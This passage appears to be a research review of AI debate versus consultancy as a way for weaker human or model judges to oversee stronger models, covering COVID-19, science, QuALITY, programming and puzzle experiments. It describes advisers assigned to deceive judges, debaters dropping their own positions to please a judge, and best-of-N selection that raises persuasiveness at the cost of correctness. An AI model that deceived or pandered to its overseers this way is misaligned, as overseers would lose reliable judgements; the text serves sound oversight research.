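In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

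In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question either one. The debaters could cite web pages that the judge did not see, including misinformation that the researchers had collected for the false side. Consultancy used only one copy. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (448 sessions) | Consultancy (448 sessions) |
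|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges right, before and after | 64%, 71% | 63%, 56% |
| Sceptical judges right, before and after | 62%, 69% | 59%, 64% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Before the debate, sceptical judges answered correctly about as often as mainstream judges, so general scepticism about the pandemic did not usually mean a false belief about the claim under debate. Scepticism also did not make wrong answers harder to correct. After a debate, sceptics corrected 46% of their wrong answers and mainstream judges corrected 43%.

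Debate's advantage over consultancy came entirely from judges who started with the right answer. In consultancy, judges corrected 75% of their wrong initial answers when the adviser argued for the truth, but only 19% when the adviser defended the answer they already held. In debate, judges always heard both sides, and their correction rate fell between those two rates.

Judges were less likely to correct a false belief when they were confident in it. After a debate, they corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had held with less than 40% confidence, but only 33% of those they had held with over 70% confidence. After consultancy, they corrected 42% of the wrong answers in the over-70% group, but the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

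The selection of judges weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges took part in consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. More careful judges might have abandoned fewer right answers under either procedure. The selection matters less for the overall rise from 63% to 70% within the debate sessions, because the same judges gave both answers.

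### Model judges with human-like personas

Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, giving it a description of a real participant's age, politics, education and COVID-19 opinions. After debates, it was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also saw the description and 77.3% when they did not. Without a description, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%.

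It is unclear why the descriptions helped. They included yes-or-no opinions on matters such as hydroxychloroquine and transmission by people without symptoms. Because the researchers had matched the claims to the survey questions, some of those opinions may have pointed the judge to the answer.

The descriptions also did not make the model vote more like the person described. After debates, the model agreed with that person on 66% of claims with a description and 68% without one. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that debate can correct a human-like false belief in a model.

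The researchers used only model judges for claims about climate change. Accuracy was steadier in debate than in consultancy, where it fell sharply when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. However, GPT-4o's verdicts in debate depended partly on whether the honest debater spoke first. Of the 184 claims, 146 were true, so a judge could have scored 79% by always answering "true".

### Unfamiliar science

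In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have only weak opinions. Participants first picked one of two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then picked one of two specific statements and rated their confidence. In this example, the specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, and that it supported exploratory research and then gave up, which is false.

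Participants answered the specific question again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single adviser. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so earlier sessions could not influence the answer. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
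| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, unlike the small fall after consultancy. As with COVID-19, the adviser corrected wrong answers at least as often as debate did, but turned right answers into wrong ones much more often. Consultancy still raised participants' average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than debate produced.

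Participants in the debate group were on average only 58% confident beforehand, so these results are more about weakly held beliefs than firm ones. Some of the answers are also open to dispute. For example, one general statement marked true is that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the fields checked them.

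### How much did the low start matter?

The debate group began nine points below chance, so random guessing could have improved its accuracy. If everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, accounting for just over half of the 16-point gain. But about half of the group would then have changed their answers, and only 23 of the 92 did.

A fairer calculation assumes that people made those 23 changes without regard to the truth. Since 59% of the group had started wrong, about 13.5 of the changes would have been corrections and 9.5 new mistakes. Accuracy would have risen by about four points, a quarter of the actual gain. People actually made 19 corrections and 4 new mistakes. Under that assumption, a split that favourable would occur less than once in a hundred experiments.

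The 16-point gain probably still overestimates the effect of debate. Two other groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them with other judges, and both started near 50%. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one and from 50% to 54% in the other, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The low start can explain almost none of this ten-point gain, because the combined group began close to chance.

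In the original debate group, the share of people answering correctly rose from 20% to 44% among those with a false general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those with a true one. The first group improved more because they had more wrong answers to correct, not because debate worked better on them. Of the 36 who started with the wrong specific answer, 13 corrected it, compared with 6 of 18 in the other group. These rates are nearly the same, as they were for sceptical and mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment. After the debate, most people with a false general belief still chose the false statement.

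### Model judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues first had eight models judge the same debates without assigning the models any belief. Each model judged the debates with the arguments in both orders.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
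| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Not reported | Not reported |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and that the relevant facts were probably already in these models' training data.

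Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 18% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with almost six times as many right answers as wrong ones. Together, the five larger models corrected 42 of their 115 wrong answers, or 37%, which is close to the rate for people. The rate varied widely between models, and Claude's was the lowest.

Gemma's accuracy fell sharply after the debates, mostly because of position bias. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Even in the better order, Gemma was less accurate than it had been before reading any debate. Llama had a similar bias toward the first argument.

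### Bias or obedience?

Because the models could already answer most of the questions, Carro and colleagues had to give the judges false beliefs, mainly by writing the false general statement into their instructions. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true specific statement only 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. This fall is not statistically significant, but Claude changed 23 of its 26 right answers and corrected only 13 of its 172 wrong ones. When the instructions contained the true general statement, its accuracy went from 91.4% to 93.4%.

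This looks like confirmation bias, but Claude may simply have been following instructions. Carro and colleagues told it to answer "authentically from this perspective". After the debate, they also told it to consider its earlier answer and not to use general knowledge, though it could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The question before the debate did not include the rule about general knowledge, so some of the fall may come from the new instructions and not from the arguments. They acknowledge that the judge may have found its instructions contradictory.

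In consultancy, Claude's accuracy with the false belief rose from 11% to 21%. Obedience to the instructions could also explain this. A judge trying to stay in character can do so easily in a debate, because one side always argues for the view the judge was assigned. It is harder in half of the consultancies, where the judge reads only arguments against that view.

Other models responded differently to the same instructions. With the false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models may have interpreted the instructions as requiring different amounts of evidence before they could change their minds.

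Another method adjusted the internal activations of the three small models to resemble those of a persona likely to hold the false belief, such as a sceptic with little scientific training and a lifelong fear of flying. This method did not tell the judge what to believe. Before any debate, Llama and Qwen still chose the true specific statement 66% and 63% of the time, respectively, compared with 25% and 45% when the instructions stated the false belief.

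This suggests that the apparent false beliefs of these two models were largely obedience to the role-play. The method was less informative for Gemma, because it lowered Gemma's accuracy even with personas meant to be knowledgeable. A more direct test would end the role-play after the debate and ask the judge which statement is true. For now, the mistakes that models made without an assigned belief are better evidence of how debate affects a model that is really wrong, although there were few such mistakes.

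### Beliefs on questions of value

Beliefs can also influence verdicts on questions of value, which have no right answers. In their 2025 experiment on such questions, Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' beliefs by asking each question several times and in different words. They kept the 145 of 300 questions that every model answered consistently. They then gave each debater a description of a judge likely to disagree with it. For example, a debater that put duty above revenge was told that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice.

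The debaters often gave up their own position to suit such a judge, but rarely did so when they had no description of the judge. This could be a problem in the original form of debate, where debaters choose their own answers. If both try to please a judge with a known false belief, the belief may go unchallenged. Assigning the answers prevents this. In the COVID-19 experiment, where the sides were fixed, telling debaters about a model judge's opinions did not lower the judge's accuracy.

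The real judge was instructed to be objective, yet on a given question it favoured one position in, on average, 78% to 86% of its verdicts, depending on the procedure. Random verdicts would have given about 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they never asked for its opinion before the debates. Some questions were also one-sided, such as whether to accept a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and an open-minded judge would answer those the same way every time.

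The judge's opinions might also explain why debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. If the judge tended to share those beliefs, debaters would have had an advantage when defending them, regardless of how well they argued. This explanation fits a second test, in which GPT-5 compared individual arguments for quality. It preferred those that debaters had written against their own beliefs, rating them clearer, more relevant and better supported. On factual questions, a false belief that the judge shares with the debaters could be hard to correct even when the honest debater argues well.

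### Do corrections carry over to related questions?

A judge who changes an answer may have learned nothing beyond that one question. In the 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues tested this by having 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, after reading the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, people might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

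These participants answered the first question correctly 50.6% of the time before the debate and the second 58.4% of the time after it. Their final accuracy was almost the same as that of the group that answered the debated question twice, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The evidence is weak, because 58.4% is not significantly above chance and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. The second questions may also have been easier. The researchers can't rule this out, because they compared the result with chance and not with the answers of people who had read no debate on the topic.

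Even a real improvement could happen without a broad change of belief. In the debate on supersonic flight, the honest debater mentioned that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A reader who remembered this could work out that a supersonic aircraft in an accident in 2000 might well have been on a commercial flight.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were clearer. With the true general belief in its instructions, it was right on 89% of the first questions and 96% of the related ones. With the false belief, its accuracy fell from 15% to 6%, so after the debates it followed the false belief even more closely on questions that nobody had debated.

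## Which errors does an opponent correct, and which does it add?

The main error an opponent corrects is the judge accepting a wrong answer because nobody has produced the evidence against it. In both QuALITY experiments, human judges' accuracy was about ten percentage points higher after a debate than after consultancy, where a single adviser argues unopposed. Debate's advantage is less consistent over tougher alternatives, such as an adviser that picks its own answer or a judge working alone.

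### Evidence that a dishonest adviser withholds

Michael and colleagues used human debaters and consultants, and found that judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The study had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, so the true difference could be between almost zero and about 20 points. Khan and colleagues, who used models as debaters and consultants, collected more verdicts and found the same ten-point gap for human judges (88% against 78%). Their model judges were right 76% of the time after debates but only 54% after consultancies, barely better than guessing.

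Dishonest advisers caused most of the errors. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges averaged −1.24 points per consultancy, partly because of the penalty for extra rounds. They would have scored better, at −1, by ignoring the adviser and stopping at once with even odds.

In both experiments, judges in consultancy most often reached wrong verdicts because they failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser (52% and 74% of errors). The table shows the main tags as shares of all sessions, calculated from the published percentages.

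| Fault | Michael: consultancies | Michael: debates | Khan: consultancies | Khan: debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | 14% | Not possible | 16% | Not possible |
| Judge trusted a dishonest adviser who had no plausible evidence | No such tag | No such tag | 3% | Not possible |
| Honest side used evidence poorly | 5% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | Not possible | 3% | Not possible | 3% |
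| Judge was inattentive | 5% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Session was confusing | 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1% |
| All wrong verdicts | 26% | 16% | 22% | 12% |

An opponent prevents many of the errors caused by missing evidence, but not all. In consultancy, the judge has to ask the right question to bring out a line the adviser would rather hide, while in debate the honest debater has to find and quote it. When the honest debater misses the line, the judge is as uninformed as before, but the researchers now count the error as poor use of evidence. This happened in 7% or 8% of debates.

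Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 do the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor liar. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only 76 consultancies, but GPT-4 told few successful lies for an opponent to expose.

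### What a second debater adds

One error that debate adds is failing to answer the opponent. In about 3% of debates, the honest debater left an attack unanswered and lost because of it. An honest adviser can't make this error because it has no opponent.

Inattention led to wrong verdicts in a slightly larger share of sessions in debate, where the judge has two cases to follow, than in consultancy. The difference was about one percentage point in each experiment, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Inattention also accounts for a larger share of the wrong verdicts in debate, but mostly because debates have fewer errors of other kinds. Confusing sessions were rare under both procedures.

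In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 75% of the judges who responded found debates easier. Judges told Michael and colleagues that human consultancies felt much harder because they could not tell whether the adviser was lying or hiding something.

Debate also did better than consultancy on claims people already had opinions about. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, judges were ten points more accurate overall after debate than after consultancy, and the gap was larger for judges with mainstream views than for sceptics.

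### Advisers who choose their own answer

In all these comparisons, the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. This is a weakness because debate might beat this version of consultancy without being better than simply asking a capable model for its answer.

Fabien Roger proposed a harder comparison in *Open consultancy* (2024). The adviser is trained to be as convincing as possible, then chooses which answer to defend. If the truth is usually easier to defend, this training will usually lead the adviser to choose the truth, even if the adviser isn't honest.

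Akbir Khan, who led one of the QuALITY experiments, argued that a judge who hears only one side can't reliably tell good arguments from bad ones. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either alone, but would choose correctly after seeing both. In his view, debate works because the judge can compare the arguments.

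Kenton and colleagues tested a version of open consultancy using existing sessions, selecting those in which the adviser happened to defend the answer it would have given if asked directly. For debate, they looked at whether the judge sided with the debater defending the model's own answer, whom they called the protagonist. The models' own answers were usually right, though less often on questions with images (71%) than on text questions.

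In open consultancy, judges accepted the adviser's choice about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they were much better at rejecting the protagonist's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones. On questions with a source text, judges were therefore more accurate overall in open consultancy than in debate. Without a source text, the strongest judge did about equally well under both procedures, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

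Debate can catch more of a model's mistakes than consultancy and still lead to less accurate verdicts. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. After consultancy, the judge endorses 80 of the right answers and 13 of the 16 wrong ones, so 83% of its verdicts are correct. After debate, the judge endorses 72 of the right answers and 7 of the wrong ones, so 81% are correct. If the verdicts are used as training rewards, the debate judge may still be preferable because it rewards about half as many wrong answers.

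The selection by Kenton and colleagues doesn't settle the disagreement between Roger and Khan, because nobody had trained the advisers to be convincing. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the second model had to argue against the protagonist even when the protagonist was right, which may explain why judges rejected more correct answers.

### Debate compared with the judge alone

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with the direct-answer baseline, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater throughout. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all three types of question, but its advantage over the judge working alone depended on the judge and on whether the debaters had a source text that the judge could not see.

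| Judge | Debate against judge alone, source text hidden | Debate against judge alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better, but only just significant |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The sets with hidden texts included QuALITY and science questions that came with an explanatory article. The other text questions covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and common falsehoods. Debate made no clear difference on image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge.

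When there was a source text, every judge did best by reading it directly. For judges who couldn't see the text, debate supplied some of what they were missing but was a poor substitute for reading it. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, it could gain only from their reasoning. Gemma may have been too weak to follow that reasoning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from it because it was as capable as the debaters.

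Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges' training also favoured the baseline. Developers train and test models mainly on answering questions, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. Results from judges trained on debates fit this explanation. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability*, the researchers trained two weak judges on debates and trained comparison judges on the same questions without any debate. Both weak judges were about six points more accurate with debate, although the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges.

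### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids the objection to forced wrong answers by letting the models choose their own positions. It compares debate with consultancy. In both, a strong model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem. In debate, a second copy of that model acts as critic and says whether it agrees, then both write two rounds of speeches. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution alone. A weaker judge sees the whole problem and the solution, and decides whether the solution is correct.

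The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests checked the programs, and a puzzle answer had to match the correct grid exactly. The researchers could therefore count false endorsements, in which the judge accepted a wrong solution, separately from false rejections.

The table shows how Qwen3.5-35B judged programs by the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The figures are per 100 verdicts, calculated from the published error rates assuming the proposer was right equally often under both procedures.

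| Solution and verdict | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, endorsed | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Correct, rejected | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Wrong, endorsed | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10.3 | 17.6 |

Almost all of the improvement is in the last two rows. The judge caught 39% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 67% after debate.

Accuracy understates this change. It rose from 80.5% to 87.9%, but a judge that endorsed every program would already have scored 73.7%. The researchers instead used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. For each kind, they calculated

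F1 = 2 × right verdicts of that kind ÷ (2 × right verdicts of that kind + all wrong verdicts)

In consultancy, the F1 score is 2 × 10.3 ÷ (20.6 + 19.5) = 0.51 for wrong solutions and 0.88 for correct ones, which gives an average (macro-F1) of about 0.70. After debate, the scores are 0.74 and 0.92, and the average is 0.83. A judge that endorsed every solution would score 0 on wrong solutions and have a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

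Readers of the researchers' online summary, *When does debate help a weak judge*, questioned this measure. A judge that guesses can change its macro-F1 by endorsing more or fewer answers, so part of a gain might not reflect better judgement. The effect is small here, since guessing would score about 0.49 at the endorsement rate seen in consultancy and 0.50 at the rate seen in debate.

The researchers responded by using Youden's J, which adds the share of correct solutions the judge endorses to the share of wrong ones it rejects, then subtracts 1. A judge that guesses scores 0 on average, however often it endorses solutions. Calculated from the figures in the table, J rises from 0.34 to 0.62, so the judge did become better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

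### Where the critic helped

The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The critic's lead, calculated from the published counts, is its macro-F1 minus the judge's when the judge sees only the solution. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | False endorsements per 100 verdicts, consultancy and debate | Critic's lead over the judge | Judge checked, consultancy and debate |
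|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points | 16.0, 8.7 | 19 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 18.3, 8.3 | 16 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 27.7, 18.5 | 12 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points | 13.5, 13.5 | −6 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 13.3, 14.9 | 1 point | 67%, 53% |

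Debate reduced false endorsements by 7.3 to 10.0 per 100 verdicts in the top three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The researchers concluded that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the criticism instead of taking it on trust.

In one programming task, the judge made good use of a criticism. The program had to build a tree in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program also accepted 3. Without a critic, the judge traced the problem's examples, which all worked, and endorsed the program. After the critic pointed out the error in the lower limit, the judge worked through a case that neither debater had run and found the failure.

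The gpt-oss judge had a similar opportunity on another task and missed it. The critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when its input was zero, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

The five pairings can't show whether both conditions are necessary, because the two conditions failed together. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was less reliable than the judge alone, so even a careful judge might have gained nothing from it. Pairing a stronger critic with a judge that rarely checks would be a better test. The checking rates are also uncertain, since Claude Opus assigned them by reading 51 to 89 transcripts per programming condition, and no person verified its work.

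More capable judges might be better at using a debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) favour this explanation in a later version of their summary, which says that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. But a more capable judge can also leave the critic with less to contribute. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3.

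The researchers first instructed the 35B judge to be sceptical of the proposer's defence, among other things. Simpler instructions raised the judge's score in consultancy and halved the gain from debate to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

### Persuasion by the proposer

Consultancy caused some of the false endorsements that debate removed. When Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions without any arguments, it falsely rejected 21.0 per 100 and falsely endorsed 16.0. In consultancy, the proposer's defence cut false rejections to 2.5 but raised false endorsements to 27.7. In debate, with a critic also arguing, false rejections fell to 0.8 and false endorsements to 18.5.

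Debate therefore helped this judge accept more correct solutions than when it saw the solution alone, but did not help it catch more wrong ones. After a debate, it still accepted almost half of the wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash made fewer errors of both kinds with debate than with the solution alone.

On puzzles, nearly all the false endorsements came from judges who adopted the proposer's rule and then checked the solution against that rule. A solution that applies a wrong rule consistently passes this check. In one consultancy, the proposer described a grid as four copies or reflections of the input, and the judge, Opus 4.5, checked the rows that the proposer had already verified. The judge never tested the rule on a puzzle example that contradicted it.

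A critic corrects this error by giving the judge something else to test. More advocacy doesn't have the same effect. When a second adviser with its own solution replaced the critic, the 35B Qwen judge's macro-F1 did not improve significantly, and the smallest Qwen judge's fell by almost six points.

### Objections that are wrong

Critics also sometimes reject correct solutions. They did so in 1% to 2% of debates on puzzles and 3% to 11% of debates on programming tasks. The researchers think it is easier to invent a plausible fault in a program than in a puzzle solution. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but left out the line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the trace.

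Judges can invent faults themselves. In another debate, both models correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected the program because of a supposed error when a variable equalled −1, even though a line in the code prevented that error.

Despite such cases, false rejections were slightly rarer in debate than in consultancy for all five pairings, so wrong objections did not cancel out the benefit of the sound ones.

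An earlier experiment, reported by Elasky and Nakasako in February 2026, was less encouraging. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The participants chose their own positions, so sometimes both were wrong, and the judge tended to endorse a plausible argument anyway. Reading the debate made the judge more likely to do this. An opponent that makes its own mistake may not expose the other side's, which leaves the judge with two persuasive cases for wrong answers.

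Faulty questions caused some of those false endorsements. On one set of programming tasks, judges' false-endorsement rate was 90% after debates and 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers later traced this increase to faulty tasks and tests, and found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task was to list the dates from a start date to an end date, including both. Two debaters correctly produced ten dates for 1 to 10 January, and the judge agreed, but the test expected nine.

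### Is the judge checking or deferring?

A judge can seem to supervise a model well without being able to spot its mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of two-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives 70% accuracy. A model is right 75% of the time. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, their accuracy is 40% + 60% × 0.75 = 85%. This is better than either achieves alone, although the person has not evaluated any arguments. As questions become harder, the person knows fewer answers and eventually copies the model almost every time.

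In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest that this strategy contributed to a well-known 2022 result by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered exam questions more accurately than people or the model alone. When they reanalysed the conversations, Recchia and colleagues found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and that accuracy was highest among people who had sent none. Longer conversations should have helped if questioning the model had exposed its errors.

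People probably also talked longer about the questions they found hardest, so the pattern doesn't prove they were deferring. On QuALITY, where people could not have known the answers beforehand, conversation length made no clear difference.

In new experiments, Recchia and colleagues compared people's accuracy with that of always trusting the model. In a pilot with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have helped, but people who saw them still did worse than if they had always trusted the model.

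In the main experiment, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. When they found nothing against the answer, many took that as evidence for it. A capable opponent could have given them reasons to doubt the answer, but this experiment had no opponent. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any procedure beat open consultancy when the judges were human and the adviser was a leading model.

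The proposer and critic experiment allows a similar comparison for model judges. The accuracies below are calculated from its published error rates.

| Judge | Always endorse the proposer | Always copy the critic | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 78% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 76% | 78% |

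Every judge did much better than it would have by trusting the proposer. But the three judges that benefited from debate did about as well as if they had copied the critic's first opinion. They checked the critic's claims in their transcripts, but this hardly changed how often they were right.

Copying worked because the critic was usually right and had no reason to mislead. The researchers told both models that they could win together and didn't assign the critic a side. A judge that copied a dishonest critic would be wrong whenever the critic misjudged or misrepresented a solution. The researchers could test whether these judges can do more than copy by giving them deliberately misleading criticism of correct solutions and counting how often they reject it.

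## Do stronger debaters make judges more accurate?

In debates about a story the judge can't see, judges have mostly been more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. When the judge can see the whole problem, persuasiveness has made little or no difference to accuracy. Persuasiveness here means how often a debater wins the verdict, whether or not its answer is right.

### Rating debaters without an answer key

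To measure debating skill without an answer key, Khan and colleagues used the win rate, which is how often the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping answers, and averaged the two results.

One experiment used 20 debaters built from four language models, with different methods to improve their arguments. The debaters competed in a Swiss-style tournament, a chess format in which players meet opponents with similar records. The four rounds took 40 matches, compared with the 190 needed for every debater to face every other. The matches used 291 QuALITY questions, and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

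The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted probability that the first beats the second is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Claude 2.1's rating is set at zero, and the other ratings are chosen to bring the predicted win rates as close as possible to the real ones. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

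To test whether persuasiveness favored correct answers, they then used the answer key to give each debater two more ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. When two copies of a model debate each other, the gap between these ratings predicts how often the judge will be right. If the model's rating is 100 points higher for correct answers, the copy defending the correct answer should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 64% of the time. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and no gap gives 50%.

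A debater's overall rating doesn't appear in this calculation, so if the debater gains 150 points on both sides, the judge will be right exactly as often as before. Stronger debaters make judges more accurate only if they improve more at defending correct answers than at defending wrong ones.

### Choosing the best of N arguments

The main method for strengthening debaters was best-of-N selection. A debater writes N versions of its speech, another model scores them, and the debater uses only the highest-scoring one. With 16 versions, there is an 81% chance that at least one is among the most persuasive tenth of the speeches the debater could write (1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81).

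The scorer was usually the same model as the judge and, like the judge, could not see the story. It read each speech with a dummy reply in which the opponent merely insisted on being right, then gave a probability that the speaker's answer was correct. In one debate about a narrator's opinion of a man posing as an alien, two versions of a speech scored 99.98% and 95%. Selecting speeches by this score favors those the judge finds convincing, with no check on whether they are true.

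Khan and colleagues also had debaters revise their speeches after criticism from another model, but this raised ratings less than best-of-N did. For GPT-4-Turbo, going from 16 versions of a speech to 32 brought no further gain. The choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than either method did.

### Opposite trends in debate and consultancy

In the tournament, models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. For three different models used as judges, accuracy rose with the debater's rating. With one of the strongest debaters, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, the judge was right 76% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 200 rating points between the correct and incorrect sides.

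In consultancy, the same selection made judges less accurate. Suppose an adviser defends right and wrong answers equally often, and convinces the judge of 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct in 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 70% overall. If selection raises the adviser's success rates to 90% and 70%, the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already defended correct answers well, so selection had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones.

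Part of this decline is unavoidable, because an adviser that always wins leaves the judge with 50% accuracy, so a high enough win rate must lower accuracy. Debate has no such limit, because one copy of the debater wins and the other loses, however skilled they are.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested best-of-N on newer models in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. The researchers measured how often the selected solution was correct rather than how often the judge was right. On the programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge liked raised the win rate but made the selected solutions less likely to be correct. Adding a critic's objection before the judge's decision removed this effect.

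On the puzzles, selecting solutions without a critic made them about 20 points more accurate, so choosing solutions to please a judge who hears no critic doesn't always make them less accurate. Making the critic more persuasive by also selecting its best objection didn't noticeably improve accuracy over an ordinary objection, but the researchers used so few problems that they could have missed a small benefit.

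### Other debates with hidden stories

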